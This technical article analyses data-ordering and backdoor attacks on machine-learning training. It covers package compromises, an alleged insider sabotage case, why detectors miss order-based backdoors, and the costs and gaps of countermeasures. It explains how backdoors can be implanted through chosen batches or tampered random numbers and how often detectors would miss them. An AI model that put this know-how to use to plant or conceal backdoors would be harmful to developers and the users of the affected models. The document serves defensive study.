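Attackers compromised several more packages in 2026. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of Telnyx and of LiteLLM, which gives programs a common way to call different language models. The attackers had obtained an access token through a compromised security scanner, Trivy, and the malware stole credentials. In October, LiteLLM was compromised again, this time with a version containing a credential stealer and a backdoor that ran whenever Python started (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework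 package and released two versions with login-stealing malware in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

The PyTorch Lightning package is the most relevant case because it runs the training loop and passes batches to the model. Its developers reported on 30 April 2026 that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code that appeared to harvest credentials. Their notice, listed in the OSV vulnerability database as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), advised users to return to version 2.6.1 and replace any passwords or keys that might have been exposed.

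The database lists the incident under "pytorch-lightning", but *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, by the software security company Safety, found that the attackers had published only to the sister package "lightning". The legitimate release process publishes both packages and a third within seconds of each other. Safety concluded that the attackers had probably bypassed that process with valid publishing credentials.

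Nobody seems to have reported that any of these packages altered a training run. The attackers mostly wanted credentials, which are easy to sell or reuse, while a slightly worse model is useful only to someone with a particular grudge or interest. Stolen credentials could still lead to a data-ordering attack later, because a cloud key or login key taken from a developer's machine may give an outsider much the same access to the company's storage or training cluster as an employee has.

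### An alleged case of sabotage

As of December 2026, no one seems to have documented a data-ordering attack outside research. The nearest known case involves an insider at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed in October that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The company said the interference had affected a research project but not its commercial projects or large language models, according to a statement quoted by Futurism.

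ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages. It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). No ruling seems to be public.

An open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, accuses the intern of modifying the PyTorch code that his colleagues used on a shared cluster, including the random seeds, the direction of the optimiser and the data loading. He allegedly made the changes inside software containers, which the company's version-control system did not track. The letter also says he publicly accused other employees of framing him.

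If the allegations are true, an insider gained the access needed for a data-ordering attack and used it to interfere with data loading. The allegations don't establish that he chose a harmful order. They also describe a cruder form of sabotage, reversing the optimiser's direction, which makes each step raise the loss instead of lowering it and would ruin a model far more quickly than a different seed.

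## Why do checks on the dataset miss these attacks?

Dataset checks look for faulty examples or labels, and a data-ordering attack doesn't create any. Sorted batches leave obvious traces in the training run or the finished model, but a backdoor built from a few matched batches may leave almost none.

### Same data, same result

Let D be the stored training set, meaning the examples and labels without regard to their sequence. Let π be the sequence of batches that the training program forms from it. The finished model depends on both, but a dataset check depends only on D. It might compute a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), list the outliers or list the doubtful labels. An honest run and an attacked run start from the same D, so the check returns the same result for both. If the check makes random choices of its own, the chance of an alarm is still the same:

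$$P(\text{alarm}\mid \text{attacked run}) = P(\text{alarm}\mid \text{honest run})$$

A check that raises a false alarm on 1% of honest runs therefore catches 1% of attacked ones, which is no better than picking runs at random. No other statistic computed from D would do better, because the equation holds for every function of D.

The equation also holds for batch replacement, as long as the check reads the stored files rather than the examples that reached the model. It fails for a check that depends on the order of the records. For example, rearranging the records in one large file changes the file's hash, which would expose an attacker who had moved 100 chosen images to the front. But training programs usually shuffle after reading the file, so an attacker who controls the shuffle has no reason to change the file.

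Detectors for poisoned data often assume a kind of attacker that excludes data-ordering attacks. *SCR* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker contributes training images and has no control over the training procedure. A data-ordering attacker instead controls the order in which the procedure uses the existing data, without adding any.

### Spectral signatures

Some detectors examine a model trained on the data, which is a harder case because the model does depend on the order. One of them, a 2018 method called spectral signatures, uses each picture's representation, the list of numbers that the picture produces in the network's last hidden layer:

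1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data.
2. For each class, the defender collects the representations and subtracts their average.
3. The defender finds the direction along which the representations vary most.
4. The defender scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction, deletes the highest scorers and retrains.

Suppose 5% of the pictures labelled "dog" actually show something else with a trigger added, and their representations lie 10 standard deviations from those of the real dogs. These pictures raise the variance along the direction between the two groups from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75, so the direction stands out. If each picture is scored by its squared distance from the overall mean along that direction, the poisoned pictures score about 91 on average and the real dogs about 1.25.

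An ordering attack adds no poisoned pictures, so the extra variance they would cause is absent. The direction of greatest variation might instead separate dogs on grass from dogs indoors. The highest scores then go to unusual but genuine photographs, and Step 4 still deletes a share of the pictures.

If the defender trains a separate model in step 1, with an honest shuffle, the attacker's order does not affect the result. A defender who examines the victim model instead might see some effect of the attack on its representations, but nobody seems to have measured one. Even if the method picked out the photographs in the attacker's matched batches, deleting them would achieve little, since the attacker could build new batches from other photographs. Retraining with an honest shuffle would remove the backdoor, with or without the deletions.

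A customer who pays someone else to train a model also cannot know that the provider trained on the dataset it claims to have used, as Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*.

### Label audits

Like data ordering, the FLIP attack leaves every image untouched. FLIP, which Dey and Islam (2026) studied in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, changes only labels. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 was enough to make a network assign the attacker's class to 99.7% of the triggered images from one class.

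One of the audits tested compares each picture with the 20 whose representations are most similar to its own, and scores it by the share of these neighbours that have a different label. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" scores 0.85 if 17 of its neighbours are labelled "dog" and the other three "cat", so an audit that deletes every picture scoring above 0.5 removes it.

The audit worked badly with representations from a model trained on the altered labels, because that model had learned to fit them. Its score for ranking wrong labels above right ones was 0.546, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With representations from DINOv2, an image network trained without the labels, the score was 0.967. Dey and Islam therefore recommend checking labels using representations from a model that wasn't trained on them.

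Auditing the dataset is good advice against altered labels, but it is useless against an ordering attack. The defender can finish the audit before training starts, so its result cannot depend on the batches. An ordering attack also leaves every label unchanged, so the audit has nothing to find. Running such a check unnecessarily can discard good data. SPECTRE, a relative of spectral signatures, stopped FLIP in one test by deleting 20% of every class. On an unaltered CIFAR-10, the same rule would delete 10,000 good examples.

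### What an attack leaves in the training run

A defender who records the batches and tests the finished model can find more. The table shows where each attack could leave a trace.

| Attack | Stored data | Training run | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class or loss-sorted batches | none | unusual batches, jumps in the loss | often much lower accuracy |
| Ordinary batches sorted by loss | none | batch losses that rise or fall in a pattern | in 2021, image accuracy 11 to 24 points lower with replayed data but only about a point lower with fresh data; no clear change on news articles |
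| Heavy replacement | none | repeated and missing examples | depends on the examples chosen |
| A few matched batches | none | a few extra or missing uses | a backdoor |

Single-class batches are easy to spot. A random batch of 128 from ten equally large classes contains 12.8 examples of each on average, with a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.4. A count of 128 for one class is 34 standard deviations above that average. Over 100 randomly shuffled epochs of CIFAR-10, the largest count of any class in any batch would be about 31, so a threshold of 40 would almost never cause a false alarm.

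Batch reordering passes this test because each batch is still a random mixture, but it leaves a trace in the order of the batches. In random order, the losses of neighbouring batches are almost uncorrelated, apart from the gradual decline as the model learns. For an epoch of 391 batches, chance alone would produce a correlation of about ±0.05. Sorting by loss should produce a much higher correlation, although the attacker's surrogate model ranks the batches only approximately.

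*The Order Is The Message* also argues that a signal in the data order can appear only as correlations between batches, leaving the statistics within each batch normal. It points out that an order that speeds up learning improves the measurements developers watch, so a healthy loss curve is not evidence of a random order. It focuses mainly on the risk that such orders could arise without an attacker. If a teacher model chooses data for a student model and is rewarded for the student's progress, the teacher could learn to use an influential order that nobody designed.

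Counting how often the model trains on each example is a more direct test for replacement. With honest reshuffling, every count is exactly 10 after ten epochs. Ten extra matched batches of 32 add 320 uses. If they replace honest batches, they also remove a similar number of uses.

An exact count of how often the model trains on each example would reveal either change, but honest runs also produce small irregularities. A program that drops the incomplete last batch leaves out 16 CIFAR-10 photographs per epoch, or 160 uses over ten epochs. If the program draws every example independently at random, each example's count over ten epochs varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, which would hide the attack. The defender also has to count the examples that reach the model, because a compromised sampler could report one order and deliver another.

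The matched batches are also hard to recognise individually, because each one is the best of 300 random batches. If a test flags a fraction α of random batches, the probability that it flags the chosen batch is at most 300α, since it would have to flag at least one of the 300 candidates.

Ten epochs in batches of 32 contain 15,630 batches. To expect no more than one false alarm per run, the defender needs α of at most 1/15,630. Each attack batch then has at most a 1.9% chance of setting off the alarm, and the chance of catching at least one of ten is at most 19%. This limit holds for every test that examines one batch at a time. A test on several batches together could do better, especially if the defender knew the trigger and could see that the batches all pushed the model towards the same wrong answer. The limit doesn't apply to loss-sorted batches, which are far too unusual to turn up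 among 300 random draws.

The loss curve mainly helps detect crude attacks, such as single-class batches. A jump in the loss alerted Marin's developers to their bad shuffle, but the models that Li and colleagues attacked with a chosen prefix kept improving. Without an unattacked run for comparison, a developer would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Shumailov and colleagues call their attack "very stealthy" because all the data are natural and some variants use every example once. Those are good reasons to expect it to pass dataset checks, but the researchers did not test any detector. *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* makes the stronger claim that tampering with the order is "nigh impossible to find in retrospect" even with extremely detailed logs. That is wrong for sorted and single-class batches if the logs record what the model received,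 but it is closer to the truth for a few matched batches.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A defender can also look for a backdoor in the model itself, without checking the data or the training run. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, needs only the model and a few correctly labelled examples. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. The patch for a backdoored class should be unusually small, because a small trigger should be enough to activate the backdoor.

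Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 20, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84 pixels. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, 10.4, that a single extreme value barely affects. The 20-pixel patch is 51 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 51/10.4, or 4.9. Neural Cleanse flags a class with an index above 2.

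This calculation doesn't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, so Neural Cleanse could in principle find one made from clean data. Nobody seems to have tried it, or any other trigger search, on such a model. Jia and colleagues mention in a footnote that reordering alone can create a backdoor, but their experiments cover only attacks that add triggers to the training data.

The triggers used in 2021 would probably be difficult for Neural Cleanse to detect, because it looks for small patches and each trigger affects about 307 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the example above, a patch that large would be well over three times the size of any other. Neural Cleanse might still succeed if a fragment of the flag pattern were enough to set off the backdoor. TABOR, a similar method, seems even less suited to a flag that covers the whole image, because it penalises large and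 scattered patches during its search.

Trigger searches can also fail against ordinary poisoning. Jia and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse by lowering the learning rate on the triggered data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports an attack that passed Neural Cleanse on three image datasets without changing any labels. If Neural Cleanse missed a clean-data backdoor, the cause might be the trigger rather than the use of clean data. A fair experiment would implant the same trigger by ordinary poisoning and by gradient matching, then compare the results.

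### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, examining the finished network is not enough to detect a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, a customer hires an untrusted provider to train a classifier. The provider uses the agreed data and algorithm but tampers with the algorithm's random numbers.

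Their main result of this kind concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network with one hidden layer. For an input x, the classifier computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training program draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It keeps these values fixed and learns the weights wᵢ. The sign of the sum is the classifier's answer.

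The dishonest provider picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·s is almost always very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, the provider adds s to an input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and if gᵢ·s is 3.5, adding s changes the cosine to −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer does too. The proof assumes that the original sum is not too close to zero, because the reversals are only approximate.

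Anyone who knew s could expose the backdoor by computing the products gᵢ·s. Without s, the altered vectors look like ordinary normally distributed ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time test can do noticeably better than guessing whether the model has a backdoor, even with all the weights, the training data and the revealed random numbers. They call this white-box undetectability, where "white-box" describes the detector's access, not the attacker's. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in regular grids of points, are hard to solve. They prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different hardness assumption.

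In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests on weights and outputs found no difference between models with and without it. This is evidence that ordinary tools are enough to build the backdoor, but no finite set of tests could confirm that it evades every efficient test.

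The setting is much narrower than modern deep learning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem covers single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution gives the detector a reference for what an honest model looks like, and no such reference exists for pre-trained models. Goldwasser and colleagues also say that their construction does not cover networks that start from random weights and then train by SGD, which is how most networks are made.

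Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. Their attack tampers only with the first layer, which must still consist of random numbers that training never changes. With the secret key, an attacker can find a different input that gives nearly the same output, rather than one that changes the answer. If the first layer compresses its input 100-fold, their bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, implies that even a detector with unlimited computing power would be right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also point out that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, an attacker without the key can find adversarial inputs at least as effective as the backdoor.

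None of these theorems is about data order. The tampered numbers go straight into the finished model and stay there, whereas data order affects a model only through SGD's updates. Nobody has proved that an attacker can choose an order that implants a backdoor and leaves the model indistinguishable from an honestly trained one.

A simpler result does apply to an attacker who only chooses the seed. Suppose the attacker tries 1,000 random seeds and keeps the run with the most useful outcome. As with the 300 candidate batches, a test that flags a fraction α of honest runs flags the chosen run with probability at most 1,000α. If the test flags one honest run in a million, it detects this attacker at most one time in a thousand, even if it examines the data, every batch and the finished model. However, the attacker can only get outcomes that honest training could plausibly produce.

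Poisoning through labels gives the attacker less secrecy than choosing the batches. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by running the attacker's own training procedure on those examples. The proof requires the randomness of training to be independent of the trigger, and an attacker who picks batches to imitate a trigger's gradient breaks that condition. A defender who had caught a few of that attacker's triggered images could still probably work out a simple rule, such as a fixed flag pattern.

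*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some kinds of tasks, a defender can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, even if detection is impossible.

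## Which countermeasures exist, and what do they cost?

The countermeasure that takes the least computing time is to have the training program shuffle the data itself and check that every example it receives is the one it requested. This stops an attacker in the storage or loading system, but not one who controls the training program. Stronger countermeasures record the training run and repeat parts of it elsewhere, which takes more computing time. Nobody seems to have tested any of these countermeasures against an actual ordering attack.

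### Shuffling at the point of use

Before training, the developer hashes each example together with its label and signs the list of hashes so that nobody can change it unnoticed. At the start of every epoch, the training program draws a permutation from the operating system's random source. It requests the examples in that order, hashes each one on arrival and compares the result with the list.

Suppose the program trains on the eight photographs from the first section and draws the batches D2 C4, C1 D3, C2 D1 and D4 C3. A reordering attacker who controls prefetching delivers C2 D1 first. The program stops because the hash of C2 differs from that of D2, which it requested. A replacement attacker delivers the first batch unchanged but replaces D3 in the second with another copy of C1. The program stops at the second C1.

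The program has to compare each hash with that of the requested example. Weaker comparisons miss some or all of the ordering attacks:

| What the program checks | Altered examples | Replacement | Reordering and reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hash is somewhere on the signed list | caught | missed | missed |
| The hash is on the list and has not yet appeared this epoch | caught | caught | missed |
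| The hash belongs to the requested example | caught | caught | caught |

Shumailov and colleagues argue that simple countermeasures are difficult, which is true of the first two checks but not the third. They also recommend that developers show where the randomness behind their batches came from, but did not build or test a defence.

One honest shuffle is enough to cancel any order the attacker imposed beforehand. Let π be the attacker's order and σ a uniformly random permutation of the n examples, which the trainer applies afterwards. For any final order τ,

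$$P(\sigma\circ\pi=\tau)=P(\sigma=\tau\circ\pi^{-1})=\frac{1}{n!}$$

so every final order is equally likely, whatever π was. This holds only if the attacker chooses π without knowing σ, since otherwise they could undo the shuffle in advance.

The shuffle also has to cover the whole epoch. Programs that stream a large dataset often shuffle only the examples in a memory buffer. If an attacker sorted CIFAR-10 by class, each class would fill 5,000 consecutive positions. A buffer of 1,000 photographs would usually hold only one class, so most batches would still contain a single class.

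Augmentation complicates the hash check, because a randomly cropped photograph no longer matches the hash of the original. The program therefore has to check the original and then crop it, in code that the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise an attacker in the prefetching queue could replay old crops, which was probably the main cause of the harm from reordering in 2021.

Hashing takes little compute. CIFAR-10 is about 154 megabytes, so a processor core that hashes 500 megabytes per second would take about 0.3 seconds per epoch. At the same speed, one core would take between five and six hours to hash 10 terabytes of text.

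Marin's 6.4 trillion tokens make about 1.6 billion sequences, so a list of their 32-byte hashes would fill 50 gigabytes. A hash tree avoids having to keep a trusted copy of the whole list. The developer hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one root hash remains, and signs only that root. Checking one sequence then takes 31 further hashes, about a kilobyte of data. The bigger burden at this scale is probably reading the data in random order, which is slower than reading it from start to finish.

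This method protects against a compromised disk, file system, data service or prefetching program. It fails if the attacker controls the code that draws the permutation or compares the hashes. An attacker could gain that control through a malicious version of the machine-learning framework or administrator access to the machine.

### Securing the random number functions

RNGGuard, which Prabhu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, protects the source of the random numbers. Their PyTorch version first searches the library's source code for every function that relies on a core random function, such as the one that draws permutations. The user then imports RNGGuard at the top of a script, and it replaces the core functions in memory without changing PyTorch's files.

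In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded from the operating system's random source whenever the script has not provided one. Dynamic mode also tests samples of 100 numbers and warns if they fit the expected distribution badly.

Prabhu and colleagues found that one epoch of training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds normally, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. The extra 117 seconds in dynamic mode come to about 2.3 milliseconds per photograph, roughly the time two calls for random numbers took in tests. Most of the extra time may therefore come from the random crops and flips, which happen for every photograph, rather than the shuffle, which happens once per epoch. If so, protecting only the data order would take much less time.

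In a separate experiment with privacy-preserving training, an epoch took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds when RNGGuard tested every sequence. Running the tests in parallel with training cut this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence cut it to 108 seconds.

RNGGuard's tests are badly suited to catching a harmful order. It warns when a result has less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, so untampered random numbers would set off about one warning in every hundred tests. It also has no access to the labels or losses. If the dataset is stored in random order, the cat photographs are scattered throughout the file, so the positions in a batch made up only of cats would look ordinary.

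RNGGuard also cannot detect a program that draws a random permutation correctly and then sorts the photographs. Prabhu and colleagues tested it against only one attack, which changed the distribution of a network's initial weights. RNGGuard detected that change, but the test did not involve batches or data order.

### Committing to the seed in advance

Fresh randomness protects an honest trainer, but an outsider cannot check that the trainer used it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed a protocol for a trainer who has to show a verifier, such as a regulator, which data produced a model. A dishonest trainer could fake the evidence by choosing batches whose gradients move the parameters towards a model the trainer already has, much as the 2021 backdoor attack imitated a poisoned update.

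The protocol prevents this by deriving the order from the data. For a dataset of examples d₁ to d_a, the seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where H is a cryptographic hash function, the symbol ∘ joins pieces of text end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Publicly known generators turn s into the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. The verifier needs only the hashes of the examples to repeat the calculation.

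Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated seed and an unrelated order. The trainer can't work backwards from a convenient order to a seed, so they can only guess seeds and check the resulting orders. Orders sorted by loss and epochs of single-class batches are far too rare to find this way. The trainer also has to choose the data before any parameters exist, so they can't design a batch to produce a particular update.

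Choi and colleagues' protocol does not stop a trainer from trying many seeds and keeping the most useful one. It includes s_rand so that honest trainers can repeat an experiment with different seeds. A dishonest developer who wanted a less fair model could vary s_rand to train with 1,000 seeds, then present the least fair result with a valid seed calculation.

A public source of randomness could close most of this gap. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method in which someone publishes a statement S, waits for a public service called a beacon to release a random number R, and then computes the seed as Hash(S ∥ R). The method is meant for choosing which records to audit, but a developer could use it for training by publishing the hash of the dataset as S. Each statement would then give only one seed. The developer could still publish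 1,000 statements and train 1,000 models, but an auditor could count the statements.

*zkUnlearner* (2025), a paper on proving that a model has forgotten certain data, picks batches with a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to compute a random-looking number and a proof that the calculation was correct. The trainer would have to commit to the key beforehand, because otherwise they could try different keys instead of different seeds. The paper's formula for turning a number r into an example's position, r mod (|D| − 1), has a small error. With eight examples, it gives only positions 0 to 6, so one example would never be picked.

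Choi and colleagues assume that the trainer is the attacker, but an honest trainer may be the victim of a compromised data loader. The commitment still helps in that case, because the trainer can compute the order the seed should have produced and compare it with the batches that reached the model, as long as the loader doesn't do the comparison.

### Checking the order from the model's memory

The verifier also needs evidence that the trainer really used the committed order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model temporarily fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For an example d and parameters W, they measure memorisation as

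$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

The trainer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each segment of training. A passage's memorisation, M, is the held-out loss minus the loss on that passage. Suppose that before one segment the held-out loss is 3.0 and the passage's loss is 3.1, so M is −0.1. After the segment, the losses are 2.98 and 2.90, so M is 0.08. This rise of 0.18 suggests that the model trained on the passage during that segment.

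The test compares this rise with the median rise for passages from the whole training set. If the claimed segment were wrong, each passage's rise would have about an even chance of being above the median. If the verifier sampled 100 passages and found 65 above the median, that would be good evidence for the claimed order, since 65 or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

The main experiments trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of each segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. The same pattern appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia language models, and it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. The pattern weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

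Verification can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The verifier samples 1% of the examples and computes four sets of losses: two for the claimed segment, measured before and after it, one for passages from the whole run, and one for held-out text. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. This excludes the computation needed to retrain any segments the verifier chooses to check that way.

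The main weakness of the test is that it can only place an example in a segment. In the GPT-2 run, an attacker could have sorted the passages by loss within each 1,000-step segment without the memorisation test detecting it. For runs with several epochs, the protocol requires at least two checkpoints per epoch. With only two, an attacker could sort each half of the epoch separately, and every batch would still contain examples of similar loss.

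Retraining a segment in the committed order could expose this sorting, but the verifier would need a reason to pick that segment. Choi and colleagues also say their method can't yet detect backdoors made with small amounts of added data. They warn that it may need changes for models that train on a small dataset for many epochs, as image classifiers do.

Their experiments covered four ways of faking a training record: joining two different runs together, inventing intermediate checkpoints, hiding extra data, and claiming data that the model never saw. They did not test the reordering attack, and answered it instead with the argument about random seeds.

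### Signed logs and partial replay

Another approach is to keep a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a hash tree built from the network's design, the training settings, the seeds, a hash of every example, the positions of the examples in every batch, and the model's parameters at regular checkpoints. The trainer signs the root of the tree.

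A verifier can repeat the whole run, which takes as much compute as the original training, or only some of the segments between checkpoints. To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

A verifier can use such a log to confirm that the trainer used the recorded batches, but not that the batches were random. If a compromised sampler sorted the data by loss and recorded the sorted positions, every segment would pass the replay. The verifier therefore also has to recalculate the order from the seed, which is quick. If the attacker records the order from the seed but trains on a different one, the record passes this check, but the replayed parameters won't match the next checkpoint. The verifier will see the mismatch only if it replays a segment that the attacker changed.

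If the verifier replays v of m segments and the attacker has changed a of them, the probability that the verifier misses every changed segment is about

$$\left(1-\frac{a}{m}\right)^{v} \approx e^{-av/m}$$

In Berghoff's example, the attacker has changed 5 of 2,500 training segments and the verifier replays 50. The attacker escapes detection with a probability of about 90%. To reduce this to 5%, the verifier would have to replay about 1,130 segments, or 45% of the training. The ten matched batches of a clean-data backdoor could all fit into one segment, and the verifier would then have to replay 95% of the segments to reach the same 5%.

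Berghoff points out that the attacker must not be able to predict which segments the verifier will replay. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this by choosing the segments with a public random value that is generated only after the provider has published its evidence.

The log also takes up storage. Berghoff estimates at most 1 gigabyte per checkpoint for a network of about 134 million parameters, or 2 gigabytes if the optimiser also stores values such as momentum. With 2,500 checkpoints, that is up to 5 terabytes.

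### Hardware noise and proof-of-learning

Replaying a segment rarely gives exactly the same parameters, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. In single precision, a common number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences.

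Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, was designed to settle who had trained a model. The owner presents the checkpoints and data from the run, and the verifier retrains selected segments. In the version Choi and colleagues use, the verifier calculates the error by dividing the distance between the replayed and recorded parameters by the average distance the two runs moved during the segment. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The verifier accepts any error below a chosen threshold.

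Later researchers found several ways to forge such a record. A forger can choose starting parameters that look random but lie close to the finished model. They can also create or select batches that move the parameters in the direction they want. The committed seed blocks both methods, but Choi and colleagues note that their tests wouldn't catch very small changes to the parameters, which an attacker could use to insert a backdoor.

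Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the noise instead of allowing for it. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters using arithmetic that gives the same result, bit for bit, on processors and graphics chips from different manufacturers. The software always adds numbers in one fixed order, which is slower than using the fastest order for each chip. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result does not depend on how many chips share the work.

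The data order is just as tightly controlled. One generator chooses which source, such as web text or code, supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With four groups of chips, the first takes windows 0, 4, 8 and so on. Adding groups changes which chips load a window but not what is in it.

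Anyone can download a checkpoint, replay a step on a single computer and compare the result exactly. Swapping one batch for another would almost certainly change the parameters, so the comparison would reveal it. Checking every step takes about as much computation as another full run, and Donaghy and colleagues hope to spread this work among many volunteers. If the volunteers chose steps at random and made as many checks as there are steps, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked.

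Exact replay doesn't show that the seed was chosen innocently. The shuffle also keeps documents from the same file together rather than permuting the whole corpus uniformly, so whoever divided the corpus into files had some influence over which documents the model saw around the same time.

### A cheaper log

Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced the storage needed for logging in *Training Witnesses* by keeping short fingerprints instead of full checkpoints. For every update, their system records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the parameters and optimiser state before and after. It adds each entry to a signed chain, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the later ones. It also replays randomly chosen updates during training.

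When training a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The design assumes that the trainer is dishonest and controls the script, the data pipeline and the storage. However, the fast version relies on a disguised program to sign the entries, and assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or alter that program.

Liu and Sharma count an update as invalid if the recorded batch couldn't have produced the recorded change in the parameters. An ordering attack passes this test, because a batch of genuine cat photographs still produces a valid update. A verifier could use the log to find repeated or missing examples and compare the sequence with a committed order, but this would be a separate check.

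### Repeating training on several providers

A customer who pays a cloud company to train a model may not be able to replay any of the training. RTTD, a method by Jia and colleagues, has other cloud companies do the replaying. One server does the whole training run in sections of k steps. For m randomly chosen sections, the customer sends the same starting parameters and instructions to n − 1 other servers and compares the models they return.

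The comparison has to allow for differences between honest servers, which may shuffle the data differently and use different hardware. Jia and colleagues limit these differences by keeping the sections short, and they compare the models' behaviour instead of their parameters. Their preferred measure, Zest, hides parts of some reference pictures and uses a list of numbers to summarise how each model's answers change.

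In the main experiment, eight honest and eight malicious servers each trained a section of about five epochs. The 16 resulting models form 120 pairs, and 28 of these contain two honest models. Honest models should be similar to one another, so the method selects the 28 pairwise distances that lie closest together. A statistical test then checks whether enough of the main server's distances belong to that group.

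The method correctly classified 239 of 240 servers (99.6%) across 15 runs. The malicious servers used eight backdoor attacks, including one that the researchers believe no earlier defence had detected. In a smaller test on a news classifier, the method correctly identified three honest servers and two malicious ones.

The extra training amounts to m × k × (n − 1) steps. In one of their examples, a run has 45 sections, and repeating five of them on four additional servers would add 20 sections of work, or 44% of the original training. An attack confined to one randomly placed section would have an 11% chance of falling in one of the repeated sections.

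The method needs honest providers that don't cooperate with the attackers. The standard version needed about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy. It also works less well when honest models differ a lot. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold to 0.1, they could no longer identify the honest group reliably. The victim models in the 2021 image experiments were also trained at 0.1, although with different networks and optimisers.

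Jia and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a reordered update would still look unusual next to updates from random batches. This is plausible for sorted or single-class batches, but less certain for a matched batch or a carefully chosen seed, because an honest server could have drawn either at random.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that the operating system and the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, so a customer can check remotely that the right code is running. If the shuffle, the hash checks and the training all happen inside the enclave, an administrator has little opportunity to change the data order. The enclave still has to check data arriving from an outside disk. It also doesn't fix faulty code, so it would not have prevented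 Marin's poor shuffle.

In 2025, Jia and colleagues described both enclaves and cryptographic verification as too computationally demanding for deep learning. That may now be too pessimistic for enclaves, since some of Nvidia's data-centre chips support this kind of protected computing. Nobody seems to have measured protection against data-ordering attacks.

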